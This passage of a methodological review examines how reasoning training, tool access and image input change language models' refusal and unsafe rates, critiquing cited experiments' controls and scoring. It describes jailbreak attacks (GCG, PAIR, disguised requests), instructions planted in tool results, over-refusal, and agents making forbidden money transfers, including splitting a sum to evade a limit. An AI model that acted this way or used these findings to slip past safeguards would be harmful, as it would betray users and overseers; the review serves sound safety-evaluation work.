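With an interaction this large, the main effect of +7 isn't very useful. A developer who always includes refusal examples should expect an increase of 2 points, and one who never does should expect 12. The researcher should report both figures. Some of the interaction may arise because a rate of 6% or 8% leaves little room for further change.

The same table shows how badly an unmatched pair can mislead. Reasoning would appear to add 20 points if we compared the reasoned model without refusal examples to the direct model with them, and to remove 6 points if we compared the reasoned model with refusal examples to the direct model without them.

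Huang and colleagues trained some of the models in such a table. Training s1.1-32B on 1,000 short, direct refusals lowered its harmful score from 60.4% to 0.8%, but also lowered its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. When they instead used 1,000 safety examples that included reasoning, the harmful score fell only to 30.8% and accuracy only to 56.3%. They didn't train the parent model on the same examples, so their results can't show whether refusal training works differently on a model that reasons.

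### Separating reasoning from reinforcement learning

Reasoning can also make a model safer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about whether a request was harmful. They first fine-tuned it lightly on traces from DeepSeek R1, then used reinforcement learning with one reward for safe answers to harmful prompts and another for helpful answers to harmless ones.

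To test which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained other versions from the same parent with the same prompts and matched compute. One version used reinforcement learning but had no traces at any stage. Another had traces but learned only by supervised fine-tuning. They trained each version with five proportions of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%. The results give a curve for each method showing how much over-refusal comes with a given level of safety, so a model can't look better just because it refuses more.

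| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Best trade-off | Second best |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worse than both | Not tested |

Adding reasoning to reinforcement learning helped, and so did replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when the model reasoned. But without a fourth version, fine-tuned without reasoning, nobody can calculate how the two changes interact. Reasoning might help only with reinforcement learning, or it might help equally with either method.

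Which method was safer also depended on the attack. Fine-tuning with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning against GCG, which uses access to the model's weights to find a harmful string of text. It was less safe against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

These results concern a model that learned to reason about safety, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains a model to reason about mathematics but not safety.

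### Removing the reasoning from safety data

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a set of 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, each preceded by reasoning about a written safety policy. They trained six models on the full examples and again on the same examples without the reasoning. Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, marked the responses to four sets of test prompts. Their average scores, converted to unsafe rates, were:

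| Model | Before training | Safety data with reasoning | Safety data without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 45.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.0% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Removing the reasoning raised the reasoning models' unsafe rate by an average of 18.5 points and lowered the chat models' by 3.6, so the effect differed by about 22 points between the two groups.

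Within each model, the only confound is the length of the examples. The contrast between the two groups is harder to interpret because they are made up of released models with different histories, and the chat models were much safer to begin with. Wang and colleagues suggest that traces disrupt what chat models have already learned about safety, but this experiment can't separate that explanation from the other differences between the groups.

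Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, removed the reasoning traces only from refusals and kept them in the answers to harmless prompts. The safety score (lower is better) rose from 29.5 to 44.4 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 19.1 to 33.7 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but improved slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6 to 27.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between reasoned answers and unreasoned refusals may destabilize a model, but acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism.

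Their score is also hard to interpret because it averages three unsafe rates with one over-refusal rate. Two other versions of Qwen3-0.6B got almost the same score despite behaving very differently. One scored 43.9, with an average unsafe rate of 31% and an over-refusal rate of 84%. The other scored 45.3, with an average unsafe rate of 60% and no over-refusal.

These experiments complicate step 4 of the recipe. If both students get identical refusals without traces, the reasoning student may fail to learn from them, but adding traces to its refusals gives it extra text about safety that the other student never sees. The researcher can keep the requests and final refusals identical and train two versions of the reasoning student, one with traces and one without. The difference between the two versions shows how much the result depends on the traces.

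### Why the studies disagree

*Self-Jailbreaking* found much more harm than Yan and colleagues did. On 313 harmful requests, its baseline models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while its reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. But when Cho and colleagues trained their three instruction-tuned chat models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the models' unsafe rates rose by only 0.6 to 4 points.

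The source of the training text may explain much of this. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself. A model that copies traces learns from text it would rarely have written, which may require larger changes to its weights. Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of different safety data for Qwen3-1.7B. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, and is 1 for perfectly predictable text. The model's own safety examples scored 1.55, and those from STAR-1 scored 7.35. To test this explanation, a researcher could fine-tune a chat model on its own correct reasoning traces. If the model still refused harmful requests, unfamiliar text would be a more likely cause of the harm than reasoning.

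*Self-Jailbreaking* lists two models as trained only by reinforcement learning, and both became much less safe. But NVIDIA built one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on copied traces. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve refusals.

The content of the traces also matters. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite one set of mathematics traces into two versions of similar length. One version took shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation for an initial answer without checking it, and the other avoided them. Averaged over the eight models, the unsafe rate rose by 14.9 points after training on the version with shortcuts and by 1.8 points after training on the version without them. Two studies that both use "mathematics traces" could therefore reach opposite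 conclusions.

The training method may also have limited the damage in some studies. Yan and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the parent's weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Developers of released reasoning models often update every weight, which could weaken refusals more. *Self-Jailbreaking* capped traces at 500 tokens, so its models may not have behaved as they would in ordinary use.

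*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* found harm in some models and not others within a single study. It fine-tuned several chat models on traces from a collection called AM-DeepSeek and, as a check, fine-tuned one of them on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions:

| Parent | Training data | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
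|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 AM-DeepSeek examples | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 AM-DeepSeek examples | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 1 | 24,000 AM-DeepSeek examples | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 2 | 10,000 AM-DeepSeek examples | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24,337 AM-DeepSeek examples | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24,337 AM-DeepSeek examples | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 MetaMathQA examples | 10.0% | 12.7% |

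The two Qwen2.5-3B rows don't establish that long traces cause the damage. The researchers acknowledge that their check "changes both corpus identity and the explicit tag convention", meaning the markers around the trace. It also doesn't separate out the effects of response length or subject. About a third of the AM-DeepSeek examples involve code, for instance, while MetaMathQA is all mathematics. Training on the AM-DeepSeek examples with the traces removed would have been a better control.

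The comparison between families has similar problems, since Gemma and Ministral had more than twice as many examples as the smaller Qwen models. The researchers also used a single training seed for these comparisons, so chance may account for some of the variation.

The two models that became less safe hardly improved at reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GPQA went from 29.7% to 28.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33.3% to 35.7%. Their scores on competition mathematics changed little compared with the variation between repeated tests. Better reasoning can't easily explain why their unsafe rates doubled. Something about the training itself seems a more likely cause, and without a control trained on direct answers, we can't rule out that fine-tuning of any kind would have had the same effect.

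### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, because training many copies of a larger model is expensive. Their results may not carry over to larger models. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, which is among the best controlled, reasoned answers lowered the 0.5B student's accuracy on general multiple-choice questions by 6.1 points and raised the 14B student's by 8.1. An effect on safety could also reverse with size.

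The evidence on safety shows no clear trend with size. In the safety-direction study, the unsafe rate rose at 3B and 7B but not at 14B, although the 14B runs used different training settings. In the STAR-1 experiment, removing the reasoning from the safety data lowered the reasoning models' scores by 36 points at 1.5B, 14 at 7B and 5 at 8B, but the 8B model came from a different family. Yet s1.1-32B, which is larger than any of these models, had one of the biggest increases in unsafe rate.

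Researchers can learn more by repeating one recipe at three or four sizes within a model family, with the same data and controls throughout. A steady pattern would give some reason to extrapolate to a somewhat larger model. It would still be weak evidence about a frontier model, whose developer may use far more reinforcement learning and add safety training during or after it. Training a finished chat model on a few thousand traces is a different treatment, whatever the model's size.

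## Isolating the effect of tool use

Tools are easier to study than reasoning training, because a developer can add them to a model without retraining it. The scaffolding describes each tool in the prompt, and the model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments. As with a thinking toggle, the model has the same weights with and without tools, so the comparison estimates the effect of using tools rather than of training.

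The confounders are in the prompt and the scoring instead. A tool condition often differs from a chat condition in several ways at once:

- The system prompt describes an agent that completes tasks, not an assistant that answers questions.
- The prompt contains descriptions of the tools.
- An instruction tells the model to act.
- The model works over several turns, so tool results separate the request from the final answer.
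- The testers count forbidden actions as failures, where in chat they counted harmful answers.

A researcher who attributes a result to tools has to separate their effect from that of the prompt and anything else that differs between the agents. A company that always ships its agent with one particular prompt may want to know the combined effect instead.

The system prompt alone can have a very large effect. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models simulated tools that held sensitive records. They kept the tools available throughout and changed only the closing sentences of the system prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt told it to check authorization first, 31% when the prompt was neutral, and 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by the prompt, varied by 21 percentage points.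 If the system prompt encourages caution in the chat condition and tool use in the tool condition, the prompts alone could produce a large difference in results.

### A transfer that a chatbot can't make

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two older open models on requests to transfer money. The rules prohibited any single transfer above $1,000, and also prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received 250 requests in three conditions: with no tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden transfers through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. This makes 1,500 runs. With tools, the models attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in these shares of runs:

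| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as calling the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues compare these figures with a violation rate of zero in the condition without tools, and conclude that tool access causes the violations. But a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, however willing it might be. They acknowledge that such violations are "not applicable by design" in that condition. An obedient model and a reckless one would both score zero there, so the score doesn't measure how willing a model is to break the rules.

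Without tools, the researchers could score only whether the model's written advice broke the rules. Llama's never did, but Mistral's did on 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies, although the abstract reports no such advice from either model. With tools, Mistral attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 18% of the emergencies, so its failure rate there was no higher than without tools, even if these two different failures are treated as comparable.

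In a better chat condition, the researchers would ask the model to write out the transfer orders it would submit, in a fixed format. The same program could then check the orders in both conditions against the $1,000 limit. The researchers scored the same event for every type of request, so the experiment's comparisons between those types are sound in this respect. Llama's rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on how they worded the request, with tools available every time.

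The reported uncertainty is too small. For a rate p measured in n independent runs, the usual approximation puts the 95% interval at

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

There were 50 requests of each type in each condition. For a rate of 85%, the margin of error is ±9.9 points with 50 runs, or ±7.0 if we pool the two tool conditions to get 100. Yu and colleagues report ±6.4, which would take about 120 runs. For the 12% rate they report ±4.2, which would take about 230. Pooling is also doubtful, because both tool conditions used the same requests and a setting that always picks the model's most likely next token, so the second run of a request may largely repeat the first. The 50-run intervals are probably more realistic. With them, the high rates would still be high, but differences between neighboring rows are less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

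### Attempted and completed violations

An attempted violation is a forbidden call that the model issues, even if nothing happens as a result. A completed violation is a forbidden call that the software carries out. The number of attempts measures the model's behavior, and the number of completions also depends on its guardrails. A bank deciding whether its system is safe to run needs both figures, because a guardrail may fail.

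For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempts in 82% of runs and completions in 41%. They conclude that guardrails stopped about half of the violations. But they counted attempts in the condition with blocking and completions in the condition without it. With nothing blocking the transfers, completions should also have been near 82% if Llama behaved the same way in both conditions.

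The gap between attempted and completed transfers may instead come from combining runs with and without blocking. The sample size for this comparison is 100, which matches the 50 runs with blocking and the 50 without. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 runs of each kind, it did so in 82 of the 100 runs, but only the 41 attempts without blocking could go through. The gap would then exist only because the researchers had switched blocking on in half of the runs. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

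Cartagena and Teixeira handled the distinction more cleanly. They recorded every attempted tool call before the software decided whether to block it, and repeated the runs with blocking on and off. Blocking made no statistically significant difference to any model's rate of forbidden attempts, although the test could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. It did reduce how often private data appeared in the models' answers, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt.

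Researchers also shouldn't rely on the guardrail to count attempts. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Llama or Mistral (they don't say which) responded to a request for $2,000 with two transfers of $1,000. A filter that checks each transfer separately would let both through and record no attempt. A separate program should check the full log of calls against the intended rule.

### Adding one change at a time

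Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, criticize Yu and colleagues for changing only whether tools were available. That design has no condition in which the model is shown the tools but has to answer in words, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it.

Rodríguez and colleagues added the changes in steps. They took harmful tasks written for agents and gave them to eight open models, keeping the text of each task the same. The first condition was ordinary chat. Next they used a system prompt describing an autonomous agent with tools, but supplied none. They then supplied the tools while still asking for an answer in plain English, and finally told the model to call them. They ran the third step with two system prompts, the full agent prompt and a milder version without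 the sentence telling the model to use tools where possible. The refusal rates for three of the models were:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | How scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% | Judge reads the text |
| Agent wording, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | Judge reads the text |
| Tools visible, milder prompt | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% | Program checks for harmful calls |
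| Tools visible, full agent prompt | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% | Program checks for harmful calls |
| Told to call the tools | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% | Program checks for harmful calls |

Llama and Gemma look almost equally safe in chat. At the last step, Llama refuses about one in ten requests, while Gemma refuses almost eight in ten. Agent wording alone had little effect on either model, which suggests that the wording isn't what makes the tool conditions less safe.

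The bottom three rows are the easiest to interpret because the scoring is the same. Adding the sentence about using tools lowered refusals by 15.6 points for Llama, 8.1 for Qwen3 and 2.1 for Gemma. Telling the model to call the tools lowered them by a further 29.9, 43.5 and 7.0 points. Much of the change between the first row and the last came from instructions to use tools, but anyone who compared only those two rows would attribute these drops to the tools themselves.

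The effect of making tools visible is harder to interpret because the scoring method changed at the same step. Llama's refusal rate fell from 96.3% to 39.5% with the same agent prompt, but a judge scored the responses for the first figure, while a program that looked for particular calls scored them for the second. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that changing the criterion could contribute to the gap.

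Scoring chat and tool use differently could bias the result in either direction. In chat, a model might reply that it has no way to send an email, and the judge could count that as a refusal. Such replies should become rarer once the model has an email tool, even if it is no more willing to cause harm, which would exaggerate the effect of tools. However, a model with tools might explain in words how to commit the crime without calling any of them. A program that looks only for calls would miss this failure, making the effect of tools look too small.

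The harmless tasks show that the first bias is a concern. In ordinary chat, the models declined between 30% and 82% of them. Gemma-4-12B had the highest rate, and in most of its refusals it said it lacked the necessary tools or access. On harmful tasks, no model gave inability as its only reason in more than about 5% of its responses. But Llama-3.1-8B refused without giving a reason in 65% of its responses, so we can't tell how many of those refusals were about safety.

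In a smaller experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed and asked the models to disclose someone else's private information. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the requests in chat but only 0.4% when told to use a communication tool. The refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be due to chance. The agent prompt therefore can't explain the largest drops, but the instruction to act changed along with the tools, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

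Most of these results come from a single response. When the researchers let the models work through the harmful tasks over several turns, refusal rates rose for four models and fell for the other four. Llama-3.1-8B's rate changed the most, rising from 7.5% to 31.6%. The multi-turn test also used different prompts and tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, but it shows that a single response can be a poor guide to some models' behavior.

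### Do the models still recognize harm?

A model might refuse less with tools because it no longer recognizes that a request is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by subtracting each model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and a new request's position along it indicates how harmful the request appears to the model.

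A direction calculated from chat requests still worked on requests with tools. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model (guessing would get 50%). So the information needed to recognize harm was still present.

At similar positions along the direction, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. The difference was largest for the requests that appeared least harmful and mostly shrank as apparent harm increased. It seems that a request has to look more harmful for a model to refuse it with tools than in chat.

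This is good evidence against the idea that tools hide the harm from the model. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the lower refusal rate, because a researcher can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. The comparison of refusals also still depends on two scoring methods. However, refusals do seem more fragile when the model has tools. The researchers attacked seven models with automatically generated text, and in all seven the attack overcame refusals more often with tools than in chat, although they tried only 8 to 12 requests per model.

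### Refused in chat, then carried out

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: one for chat, one with tools, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. Across five models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools but no extra pressure.

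This measure can only show tools making a model less safe. It counts requests that the model refused in chat and carried out with tools, but leaves out those it answered in chat and handled safely with tools. Counting every request gives a different picture:

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
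| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

In the last three rows, the failure rate is lower with tools than in chat. The first two columns measure different failures, so this doesn't prove that tools made these models safer. A model can fail to refuse without giving useful help, and it can avoid unsafe calls by rarely calling tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones.

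Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording of their prompts changed along with the tools, because the tool prompts asked for specific tools and the chat prompts didn't. The results show that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee safe behavior with tools, but not how much of the difference comes from the tools.

Counting only the harm that follows a tool call can also miss harm. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven models a tool that fetched a web page, and had one judge score the answers whether or not the model used it. Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests. Counting only harm that followed a call would have given it a failure rate of 7.8%, the lowest of the seven. But it often answered harmful requests from memory, and including those answers raised the rate to 67.2%.

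The opposite mistake is to score the text of a response and ignore its tool calls. In the same experiment, 33.6% of the calls that models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. A judge who saw only the text could count those responses as safe, although the model had already used the tool.

### The same failure on both sides

When a tool only gathers information, a harmful answer can count as the failure both with and without the tool. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on harmful requests about pictures. With tools, the models could zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the picture before answering. The same judge decided whether each final answer was a refusal.

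Every model refused less often with tools. The average drop over three test sets ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These drops are much smaller than the 84-point drop in Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, but they are better evidence that tools have an effect because the scoring didn't change.

The instructions still differed, so the researchers used a factorial design, testing five proprietary models with and without tools under two styles of prompt. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a structured one. Changing the prompt style changed the failure rate by at most 0.5 points.

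They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The average failure rate was 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one. New visual information from zooming therefore doesn't explain the failures, and something about the process of calling a tool is a more likely cause.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results make the harmful request less prominent. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were more common when it made more calls. But the researchers didn't assign the number of calls. A model that refuses at once doesn't need to call any tools, while one that is likely to comply may call several, so the tendency to comply could explain both the calls and the failures.

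Their second test is stronger. Repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This fits their explanation, but repeating the request might also make a model more cautious in chat without tools. Running the same test there would show whether the benefit is specific to tool use.

### When tools lower the failure rate

In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)*, Hajizadeh (2026) found that GPT-4o's harmful compliance fell from 58% to 20% when disguised harmful requests were presented as tool results instead of user messages. A drop this large is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 50 requests.

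This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Rodríguez and colleagues gave models tools for carrying out a user's request, whereas in Hajizadeh's experiment the request itself arrived through the tool. Outsiders can plant instructions in web pages and documents, so it is reasonable for a model to give instructions in a tool result less weight than instructions from its user. GPT-4o may have complied less for this reason, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

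A failure rate can also fall because a model uses its tools less. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, but the share without any calls also rose, from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. DeepSeek improved mostly by using its tools less, rather than by getting better at telling forbidden calls from permitted ones.

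Whether tools make models less safe depends on what the tool does and what counts as failure. A researcher has to specify whether the tool supplies information, carries out actions or delivers the request, and whether failure means a harmful answer, an attempt at a forbidden action or a completed one.

### A ladder of conditions

A researcher who wants to know which change matters can build on Rodríguez and colleagues' design, using the same weights and the same requests throughout:

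| Condition | Tools supplied | Instruction | What the change from the previous row shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | None | Answer in words | Starting point |
| Agent wording | None | Answer in words | Effect of the system prompt |
| Unrelated tools | Tools that can't help with the request | Answer in words | Effect of seeing any tools |
| Relevant tools | Tools that could carry out the request | Answer in words | Effect of having the harmful action available |
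| Free choice | The same relevant tools | None | Effect of letting the model choose how to respond |
| Told to act | The same relevant tools | Call the tools | Effect of the instruction |
| Several turns | The same relevant tools, with results returned | Call the tools | Effect of continuing the task |

The system prompt should stay the same from the second row down. It shouldn't describe tools as available when the model doesn't have them, because that can lead to replies about missing tools. The free-choice row is often closest to a real product, because users seldom specify whether the model should answer in words or call a tool.

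In every row, one judge should see both the text and the tool calls, and decide whether the response as a whole gives real help with the harmful request. For the rows with tools, the researcher can report attempted and completed calls separately. If the harm exists only as an action, such as a transfer above a limit, the researcher should ask the model to write the order in the rows without relevant tools, so that the same failure is possible in every row.

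Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart that uses the same tools. Nawal and colleagues paired each harmful request with a request to summarize the same web page. The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the summaries, compared with 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, so Mistral-7B's low rate on harmful requests was not due to a general inability to use the tool. But when the harmless task was protective or educational work on the harmful topic, Mistral called the tool only 33% of the time, a drop that the summaries alone would not have revealed. The other six models almost always called the tool on these tasks.

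The harmless tasks can also reveal how much of a fall in refusals has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a model declines 90% of harmful tasks in chat and 55% with tools, while its rate on harmless tasks falls from 40% to 5%. Both rates fall by 35 points:

(55 − 90) − (5 − 40) = −35 + 35 = 0

With tools, the model may simply have stopped giving replies such as "I can't send emails". If the harmless rate had fallen only from 5% to 3%, the result would be −33, and a loss of caution would be a much more likely explanation.

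This subtraction assumes that missing tools cause as many refusals on harmful tasks as on harmless ones, which may be wrong. In Rodríguez and colleagues' chat condition, Gemma-4-12B mentioned missing tools or access in 64% of its responses to harmless tasks but only 25% of those to harmful ones. Subtracting the full change would then remove too much and could hide a real loss of caution. The researcher should report both sets of rates and have the judge record the reason for each refusal.

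## Isolating the effect of image input

A developer can give a model tools without changing its weights, but a text-only model usually needs further training before it can accept pictures. Comparing a vision-language model with the language model it was built from therefore mixes two effects. The training may have changed how the model answers plain text, and adding a picture may change the answers even when the weights stay the same. If the training made the model less safe, even customers who never upload a picture are affected, whereas a problem caused by the pictures themselves calls for extra protection only on requests that include them.

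### Four cells, one of them empty

In the notation used for reasoning, t = 1 now means that the model has had the training to accept images, and u = 1 means that the prompt includes a picture:

| | Text prompt (u = 0) | Prompt with a picture (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent language model (t = 0) | Y(0,0) | Empty |
| Adapted model (t = 1) | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

Training changes text answers by Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), and adding the picture changes the adapted model's answers by Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). The fourth cell, Y(0,1), is empty because the parent has no image encoder. Attaching one without any training would give the parent vectors it has not been trained to use. Without this cell, we can't calculate the interaction, which would show whether a picture affects the parent as much as it affects the adapted model.

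A caption can partly replace an image. Both models can read "a photograph of a handgun on a table", so an evaluator can add that caption to the request and compare their answers. This shows the effect of the training when both models have the same information. Comparing the adapted model's answer when given the caption with its answer when given the image shows what changes when the information comes as an image. But a caption leaves out detail, and it may name a danger that the model would otherwise have had to identify from the image.

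Models trained on images from the start of pretraining have no text-only parent, so the top row is missing and an evaluator can estimate only the effect of the picture.

### What the training does to text answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filled the other three cells. They started from LLaMA-2 Chat, a 7B chat model from Meta, and followed the recipe of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Before training, they removed any examples that automatic filters marked as unsafe. The first stage trains only a projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The second stage trains both the projector and the language model on questions about pictures.

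They then swapped LLaMA-2 Chat for Vicuna, another 7B chat model, and kept the recipe the same. One automated judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the harmful requests for both:

| Parent | Unsafe rate of parent, text | Unsafe rate of adapted model, text | Unsafe rate of adapted model, pictures | Over-refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 10.4% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 68.0% → 19.6% |
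| Vicuna | 11.6% | 58.7% | 97.3% | 27.3% → 25.3% |

The text requests were the same before and after training, so the training caused the increases of 44 and 47 points. The over-refusal rates suggest that LLaMA-2 Chat became less likely to refuse requests of any kind, including harmless ones it used to decline. Vicuna declined about as many harmless requests as before, so a general drop in refusals can't explain its increase.

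The further rise with pictures, about 42 points for LLaMA-2 Chat, is harder to interpret because the picture tests used different requests from the text tests, and some of the rise may come from that difference.

Because the data was filtered, harmful training examples probably didn't cause the LLaMA-2 Chat result. This is less certain for Vicuna, because its scores match those of the public LLaVA v1.5 7B on every measure the paper gives for both, and LLaVA's developers trained that model on the unfiltered data. Lee and colleagues also had no text-only control for the harm that any fine-tuning can do, such as another copy of the parent model trained on the same examples with a caption in place of each picture.

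### What a picture does to a fixed model

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, kept each model's weights the same and varied the picture. They used 1,110 harmful requests from a test set called VLSafe, each paired with a harmless photograph. The unsafe rates were:

| Input | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
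| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and photograph with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and original photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

For LLaVA 7B, the original photograph added 60 points, a blank picture added 55, and the caption added less than four. The presence of a picture therefore mattered much more than what it showed.

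Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model learned to refuse from text, and that a picture moves its internal state away from the region where that training works. When they plotted the states, inputs with and without pictures formed separate clusters. This alone is weak evidence for their explanation, because inputs that different would probably do so anyway.

Their intervention is more convincing. They measured how far a corrupted picture shifted the model's internal state for each request, then removed that shift while the model answered. LLaVA 7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to about 3%. The shift seems to matter. However, the correction pushes the model towards the state it would have had without a picture, so we would expect it to answer more like it does when given only text.

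Liu and colleagues describe their text-only conditions as tests of the "backbone LLMs", but they appear to have given the text to the adapted models. That measures Y(1,0), the adapted model on text, rather than Y(0,0), the original model on text, and Lee and colleagues showed that the two can differ widely. The two studies also report very different unsafe rates for LLaVA 7B's text answers, 1.9% and 58.7%. They used different judges and different requests, and many of Lee and colleagues' requests were disguised. Their adapted LLaMA-2 Chat was unsafe on 58.1% of the disguised requests but only 26.2% of a plainer set, so image training may mostly harm how a model handles disguised requests.

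Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) extended the account to training in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. They measured the distance between the internal representations of images and text in five models and found that it had a correlation of 0.71 with the unsafe rate. With only five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong almost one time in five. Their training experiment is better evidence. Adding a penalty for this distance to the first stage of LLaVA's training lowered the unsafe rate by up to 16.3%.

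### Stricter or looser?

Not all newer models become less cautious when they receive a picture. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models, five of them with thinking both on and off, for 22 settings in total. In each setting, the model received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky, with and without a blank white picture.

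They used signal detection theory to separate two things that a refusal rate combines. One is how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other is how readily it refuses in general. Write H for the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F for the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0. Then:

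separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher threshold means that the model refuses less. For one version of LLaVA, called Clean, the blank picture lowered H from 61.8% to 29.3% and F from 20.9% to 4.8%:

| LLaVA Clean | z(H) | z(F) | Separation d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Blank picture | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

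The model told the two kinds of request apart as well as before, but it refused far fewer of both. Testing the harmful requests alone would have shown only that refusals fell by 32.5 points.

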